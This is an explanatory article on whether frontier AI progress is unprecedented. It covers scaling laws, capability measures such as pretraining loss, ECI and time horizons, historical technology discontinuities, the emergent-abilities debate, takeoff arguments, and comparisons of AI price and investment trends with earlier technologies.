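# Is frontier AI progress unprecedented, and can forecasting and governance keep up?

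## The claim and the measures used to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not released. The best-known families in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. All are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to write software, do mathematics and assist with research. Some researchers and company leaders claim that frontier AI is advancing in a way no earlier technology did, and that the usual methods of forecasting and governing technology cannot keep up. Others accept that AI is important but expect it to develop roughly as electricity or computing did.

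Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent advocate of the claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation of AI. He added that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted the speed of AI progress with that of the US Congress, which can take several years to act, and suggested that AI may alter the economy far faster than previous technologies did.

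Put together, these essays make five separate assertions:

1. Frontier AI improves faster than earlier technologies did.
2. Its progress has recently sped up.
3. AI systems are helping to cause the speed-up, by doing part of the research that produces better AI systems.
4. The effects will reach the economy quickly.
5. Forecasts, laws and safety tests fall behind as a result.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Historical records of price and performance help compare AI with earlier technologies, but they cannot show how much research AI does inside Anthropic or OpenAI. One premise also does not imply the next. Progress could speed up because companies spend more money, without any help from AI, and a law that takes four years to pass can fall behind a technology that improves at a steady rate.

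A drug company's head of research could believe that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology, and that its progress has recently sped up, but still expect it to change almost nothing about the medicines on sale this decade. The reason would be how long approval takes, rather than doubt about any measurement of what AI can do. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. *AI in 2030*, a set of projections from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded that AI's contributions were unlikely to lead to approved products by 2030 under the current rules.

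In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) says that belief in most of the five premises is common among people who work on AI and AI safety, and that some pioneers of the field and some forecasters with strong records share it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is in the same camp. Three of its members, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), called slowing AI's fundamental advances urgent in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The sceptics include many economists, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. They mostly grant that AI's abilities are growing rapidly but doubt the speed and scale of the effects, and Williams leans towards their view. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the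 AI Revolution*, takes the middle position that institutions can govern AI's typical effects but extreme outcomes remain possible.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build these models in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a computer that predicts text well can store it in less space, recording only the corrections to its predictions.

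The second stage is reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests, and the training program strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes a similar division, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the "harness", the software around a finished model, lets the model apply it.

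Progress can therefore come from either stage or from the surrounding software, and most measures capture only part of this.

### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As Raschka explains, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, one given a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30, and one given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty on average as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

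A scaling law is an empirical formula for how loss falls as developers use more resources. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For computing power the law has the form

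L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.050. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. For a model that starts at a loss of 2.00, the law gives:

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
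| 1× | 2.00 | – |
| 10× | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 100× | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 0.17 |

The returns diminish steeply. The first fall in loss, of 0.22, takes nine extra units of compute, and the last, smaller fall takes 900. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

The simple formula cannot hold forever, because no predictor can guess text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) therefore uses a version with a floor:

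L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, but E stays constant. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that different experiments can give different exponents, and advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

A scaling law also contains no dates, so a forecast based on one needs an assumption about how fast compute will grow. Epoch AI found that training compute had risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the 2020 exponent, that growth alone would lower loss by 7 to 8 per cent a year. A faster fall would point to better algorithms, faster growth in compute, or training data that more closely resemble the test text.

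### What each measure counts and leaves out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about six operations per parameter for every token of training data. By that rule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train once on 23 billion tokens. Compute is a good guide to cost, but it leaves out improvements in how efficiently developers use it, which may be large. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

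Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms and data by multiplying training compute by the gains from them. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers can't measure effective compute directly. They have to infer the multiplier from another measure, often pretraining loss, so effective compute omits any gains that measure doesn't capture.

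A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It leaves out work that is hard to score, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all come close to full marks. METR (2026) points out that developers can turn any task that a computer can grade into training material, so models may do better on such tasks than on ordinary work.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, drew on nearly 40 of them when Epoch AI introduced it. Its statistical method infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of the same tests, and success on harder benchmarks is stronger evidence of general ability. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, on a scale that Epoch AI fixed by setting the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 150. According to *Predicting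 Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI, which uses Epoch's method and adds the company's own benchmarks. An index covers only what its benchmarks test, and it can give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field.

The time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. METR estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

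Readers misunderstand the time horizon more often than any other measure. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner. An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. METR measured it mostly on software and research problems, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The test tasks are all self-contained, so the time horizon does not measure collaboration, which most human projects lasting months require.

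Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimated that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, ECI scores at a constant loss still rose about half as fast as the best scores in that group. Comparing companies is harder still, because the loss depends on how each one splits text into tokens and which test text it chooses. A company could also manipulate the figure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that can never produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite.

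### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Some of these quantities vary so widely that an ordinary chart hides most of the data. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about two seconds and that of GPT-5 at around three hours, 5,400 times as long. On an ordinary chart one metre tall, with GPT-5 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so going from two seconds to four takes up as much height as going from two hours to four.

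Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on such a scale, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. The 5,400-fold rise is a little over twelve doublings in the six and a half years between the two models, or about one every six months. A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, so shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to almost elevenfold. By the same formula, training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year, doubles every five to six months.

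On a logarithmic chart, acceleration appears as an upward bend, which means the doubling time is getting shorter. On an ordinary chart, even steady exponential growth curves upward, so a steep curve is not evidence that the doubling time has shortened. Measurement error is also easier to judge in doublings. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or roughly seven months of progress at the long-run trend.

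Log-perplexity is already a logarithm, and the ECI behaves somewhat like one, since a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. Analysts can therefore plot both on ordinary axes and compare slopes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. These ratios are not directly comparable, because loss has no fixed relationship to ability. A sevenfold faster fall in loss need not mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

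## Fast growth, jumps and changes of regime

People who call AI progress unprecedented may mean any of four things. A high but steady rate means that a quantity grows by the same large factor every year. A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate, with or without a discontinuity. A regime change is a change in the process that generates a trend, so that the old trend no longer predicts new data.

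The table gives an invented score under each description. All four versions double every year at first.

| Year | Steady rate | Discontinuity | Acceleration | Regime change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 | 256 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 24 |

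Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The discontinuity appears as two parallel lines with a step between them, because in year 3 the score reaches the level that the old trend would have reached in year 7. A forecaster can use the old slope again after the step, starting from the higher level, but using it after an acceleration produces an error that grows every year.

The regime change in the table is a slowdown, because the score stops doubling and gains 4 points a year instead. A regime change can also produce a jump or an acceleration, so identifying one requires evidence about the cause, not just the shape of a curve.

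Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, went through three of these changes almost at once. The record temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 and 1987 researchers found that certain ceramics exceeded this limit. One worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Both the jump and the faster growth came from this new class of material.

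### Measuring a jump in years

The superconductor figures come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the research group last substantially updated in 2020. Its authors wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. They measured each jump by how early it arrived:

size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ previous rate per year) − years since the last data point

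AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms of the quantity.

The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Old records are often sparse or erratic, which can make an ordinary data point look like a jump, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend. The group called the jumps that did "robust".

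AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 were caused by ten events and occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. These rates are upper bounds, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and the 90-kelvin superconductor.

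- **Thresholds.** Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one finally could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles and nuclear chain reactions also had thresholds to pass.
- **Features that few people were trying to maximise.** The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for all other trends.
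- **A new rate of progress afterwards.** Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. However, ten years is a coarse threshold for language models, because a single step as large as all the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026 would not reach it.

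### How the assumed curve changes the answer

The oldest jump in the collection shows how much depends on the curve that a researcher chooses. According to Grace's data, the tallest human structures took about 7,000 years to go from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, stood 62.5 metres tall. If the earlier trend was linear, height had been growing by 8 metres every 7,000 years, and the pyramid's extra 49.5 metres were worth

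49.5 ÷ (8 ÷ 7,000) ≈ 43,000 years of progress.

If the trend was exponential, height had been multiplying by 2.6 every 7,000 years, and the pyramid multiplied it by 4.8:

7,000 × ln(62.5 ÷ 13) ÷ ln(13 ÷ 5) ≈ 11,500 years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives a third figure, about 9,000 years, by treating the early trend as exponential and subtracting the time since the previous record. There are too few earlier structures to show which curve is right. The pyramid counts as a large jump on any of these figures, but the size of the jump varies almost fivefold between them.

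Choosing a different growth curve nearly removes the Great Eastern's jump in ship size. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of warships, the closest available comparison. But the size of Royal Navy warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that grows faster and faster and would reach infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Grace calculated that the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, and that the warships had no ten-year jumps. One formula then covers the whole warship record, so warship growth accelerated without a change of regime. The hyperbola still predicted later ship sizes poorly, because by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

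### How the choice of measure creates or removes jumps

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the past trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead for the tallest freestanding structure existing at the time. The all-time record had barely risen since the pyramids, while the height of the tallest existing freestanding structure rose and fell as cathedral spires were built and lost, so its recent trend was much faster. Similarly, the first transatlantic telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead of the past trend for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

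AI researchers had the same argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

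In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is about p^L. For five digits:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
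|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong digits falls steadily. But on a test that counts only perfect answers, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. It may even be exactly zero at first, since a model that is right 0.2 per cent of the time will usually fail every question in a test of 100.

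Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

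Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks the loss improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation. Later experiments support them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 datasets. Performance on eight improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which contained examination questions and mathematics problems, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of examination questions, the threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

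*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of the text small models produce change suddenly during training. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing this by checking whether a jump survives continuous scoring, different prompts and the removal of worked examples from the prompt.

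A strict score may still be the right one for a user. An accountant who needs every digit to be correct gets little from the models in the table's first three rows and much more from the model in the fourth. Smooth progress in the average can therefore suddenly change what people can delegate.

### Steady gains across thousands of work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT tested whether this happens in ordinary work. They contrasted two patterns. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks together.

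The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those where a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time. They used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of these tasks, and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that it came from an AI. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

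Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers were acceptable and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Task length made surprisingly little difference. Making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. In METR's data, mostly on software and research tasks, the corresponding drop is 1.08, which would reduce 60 per cent to about 34 per cent. Newer models were better by about the same amount at every task length. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

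How fast this progress looks depends on the measure. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, while the length of task that models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates based on benchmarks. Both figures describe the same improvement. When success hardly depends on task length, a small gain in success greatly increases the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If success fell with length as steeply as METR found, the same gain would double task length only about once every eleven months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

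They project that if the trend continues, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in compute may slow.

The study is good evidence against sudden jumps in the period and kind of work it covers, but both are limited. Each example contained all the information the model needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words, which excludes work that involves using software or dealing with colleagues over several days. The trend rests on six quarters of data, and the newest model dates from August 2025, so the results cannot show whether progress sped up in 2026.

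### Continuous progress can still be very fast

Even without sudden jumps, AI may progress too quickly for institutions to respond. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made this point in debates about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his view that AI would bring "a further increase in rate but not a discontinuity". World economic growth has sped up before, and he sees AI as the next such increase.

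On a hyperbolic growth curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, for example 16 years, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three doublings, an eightfold increase, take seven years, even though growth never departs from the curve. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

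He expects continuity because many people are trying to build useful AI. Before anyone has an extremely powerful system, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with Christiano in 2021 and replied that smooth trends are much easier to find in hindsight. After a breakthrough, someone can usually pick a measure on which it continued an existing trend, but people beforehand did not know which measure to watch or what a given value would mean in practice. He also expected regulation and other obstacles to keep AI from having much effect on economic output until very late, so output might give little warning. He has also pointed to human evolution, where a fairly modest change from the brains of other apes led to abilities, such as building rockets,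 that other apes lack entirely.

The evidence on emergent abilities gives some support to Yudkowsky's first argument, since the smooth fall in loss did not show when models would pass MMLU. The history of technology is more mixed. Grace notes that an observer could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles by watching rockets, even though planes held the record. Rockets were visibly improving faster than planes and had to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean at all. The MIT results fit Christiano's picture, but they come from models still far from the level at which he and Yudkowsky disagree.

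### Testing for a change in slope

The usual way to test whether a logarithmic chart really bends is a segmented regression. The analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a break date:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here y is the measure, such as the logarithm of the time horizon, t is the date and T is the break. The slope is b before T, when the last term is zero, and b + c afterwards, so c is the change in the rate. If the confidence interval for c excludes zero, the data are evidence for a bend rather than a single line. To allow for a jump as well, the analyst adds a constant to the model for all dates after T.

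Few data points make the test fragile. Suppose the old trend was two doublings a year, the pace has really risen to four, and developers release one leading model each quarter. Suppose also that measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly in line with METR's. If an analyst fits a separate line to the recent models, these are the estimates to expect:

| Models since the break | Time covered | Typical range of the estimated pace |
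|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 1.2 to 6.8 doublings a year |
| 5 | 1 year | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 10 | 2¼ years | 3.6 to 4.4 |

Three models are too few to distinguish a real doubling of the pace from no change. Ten are enough to make it obvious, but by then more than two years have passed. To deal with this, AI Impacts used a rule of thumb and generally recognised a faster trend only from its third data point.

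Analysts rarely know the break date T beforehand, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Random errors will make some date look like a bend, so the usual 5 per cent significance threshold is too lenient. Analysts have to use a stricter threshold, or simulate data with no bend and count how often the search finds one anyway. The same problem arises when someone notices a bend on a chart, such as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026, and only then tests for it.

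A significant result also doesn't establish a regime change. Two straight lines fit a smooth, upward-bending curve better than one, so a segmented regression on the data for the Royal Navy's warships would probably report a break even though a single hyperbola fits all the data. Comparing the two lines with a smooth curve can help, but with a dozen points both often fit about equally well. Their forecasts can still differ greatly, because the two-line model predicts that progress will continue at the new rate, while the curve predicts that it will keep accelerating.

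## How AI compares with earlier technologies

The first of the five premises, that frontier AI improves faster than earlier technologies did, is the easiest to check against the historical record. The table compares AI with earlier technologies on five measures. A cost that falls "2-fold a year" halves every year.

| Measure | AI | Earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per year | 13-fold, 2023–2026 | DNA sequencing 1.9-fold; computing 1.5-fold; solar panels at least 1.17-fold, over 30 years; lithium batteries 1.15-fold; electricity 1.05-fold, in the century to 1973 |
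| Growth of inputs per year | Training compute 5-fold, since 2020 | Transistors per chip about 1.4-fold, since the 1970s; US railway track 1.13-fold, 1840–1860 |
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 1.2–1.3%, October 2025; 2.5%, third quarter of 2026, counting all computers and telecoms equipment | Railways 6%, late 1800s; telecoms 1%, about 2000 |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic together: $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $105 billion in August 2026 | Technology companies earning over $1 billion a year very rarely double in a year |
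| Adoption | 39% of US adults under 65, August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch | Internet about 20% after two years; personal computers about 20% after three; electricity 35% of US homes in 1920, 68% in 1930 |

AI leads on every measure except investment, since railway investment was once a much larger share of the American economy. But the figures for AI and the older technologies often measure different things, most clearly in the case of cost.

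### Three ways to measure the price of AI

David Roodman measured the 13-fold fall for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which he and Lynette Bye summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. He measured the cost per question, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token.

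In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8 per cent (0.53^4) of the original, which is about a 13-fold fall.

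The price in the GPQA example fell more than 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices drop fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Prices fall by 66 per cent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

They also describe AI's price as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples appear to be ratios of logarithms, since dividing AI's 13-fold annual fall by 54 would mean that electricity became more expensive. Dividing the logarithm of 13 by 54 gives a fall of about 5 per cent a year. The table's figures for DNA, computing and batteries come from the same calculation. The solar panel figure comes from Robeco's *Economic AI*, which gives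 a fall of more than 99 per cent over 30 years.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall in AI's price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They used benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

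where the cost is that of running the whole benchmark and t is the date. The term with the score accounts for differences in quality, so β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models that perform equally well. When the researchers included models that were poor value for money, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Both estimates follow the cheapest way to reach a given standard. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead follows list prices across the market from January 2025 to July 2026, using a hedonic index, a method statisticians developed for products such as computers. The index estimates how price depends on quality among all the models on sale, and then how much the price of the same quality changes from month to month.

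Measured this way, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent). Tracking each model's own list price showed a fall of only 7 per cent, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and usually release a better one at a similar price. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but that result relies on token counts from a single date and covers too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's estimate.

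Zhu's estimate would put AI's rate of price decline between those of computing and DNA sequencing, so the rate would not be unprecedented. The right estimate depends on the question. Roodman's suits a small clinic that wants last year's best performance as cheaply as possible, while Zhu's suits a government statistician who wants to adjust AI prices for quality across the market.

### What the price comparison leaves out

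Electricity customers paid for kilowatt-hours, which did the same work in 1973 as in 1900, whereas AI customers do not pay for a score of 75 per cent on a science exam. A company that uses AI to write software also pays for failed attempts, tests of the output and staff to approve it, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year.

Many customers also want the quality of the latest models rather than last year's. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved about half as fast at a fixed cost as it did when cost could rise.

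If test questions leak into the training data, a small, cheap model may reach a score that once required a large one, without any gain in ability. Zhu could apply one check to nine benchmarks and found signs consistent with such leakage in six. Leaving out those six roughly halved the estimated fall in price under two of three statistical treatments.

Investors may also be covering part of the cost. According to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. But subsidies probably can't explain most of the fall in prices, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which many companies compete to run, also became much cheaper. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues still found that prices fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to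 better algorithms.

The time periods differ as well. Roodman and Bye compare a few years of AI with a century of electricity. A chart from the investment firm BOND starts each technology at "Year 0", but this is the first year with data, not necessarily the year the technology was introduced. Such a chart can therefore compare the early years of one technology with a later stage of another.

A fairer test compares each technology's fastest years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $7.1 million in October 2007 and $7,700 in October 2011, a 5.5-fold fall each year. Roodman's average for AI is still much faster than that, but the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range is not. AI's price fall is therefore among the fastest on record, but whether it is the fastest depends on how it is measured.

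### Inputs and investment

Growth in AI's inputs is easier to measure, and more of it comes from higher spending than from better technology. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, the growth in cost and in computing power per dollar gives slightly over 5-fold a year (3.5 × 1.5), and higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

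Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Growth in computing power has already slowed. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But computing power doesn't account for all of the gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

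Most of the money comes from a few large companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

AI investment is large relative to the economy, but not yet a record. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.3 per cent of US GDP for AI investment in 2025, compared with 1 per cent for telecoms at the height of the internet boom and 6 per cent for railways in the late 1800s. The wider technology boom of the 1990s also raised investment by more than AI had by 2025.

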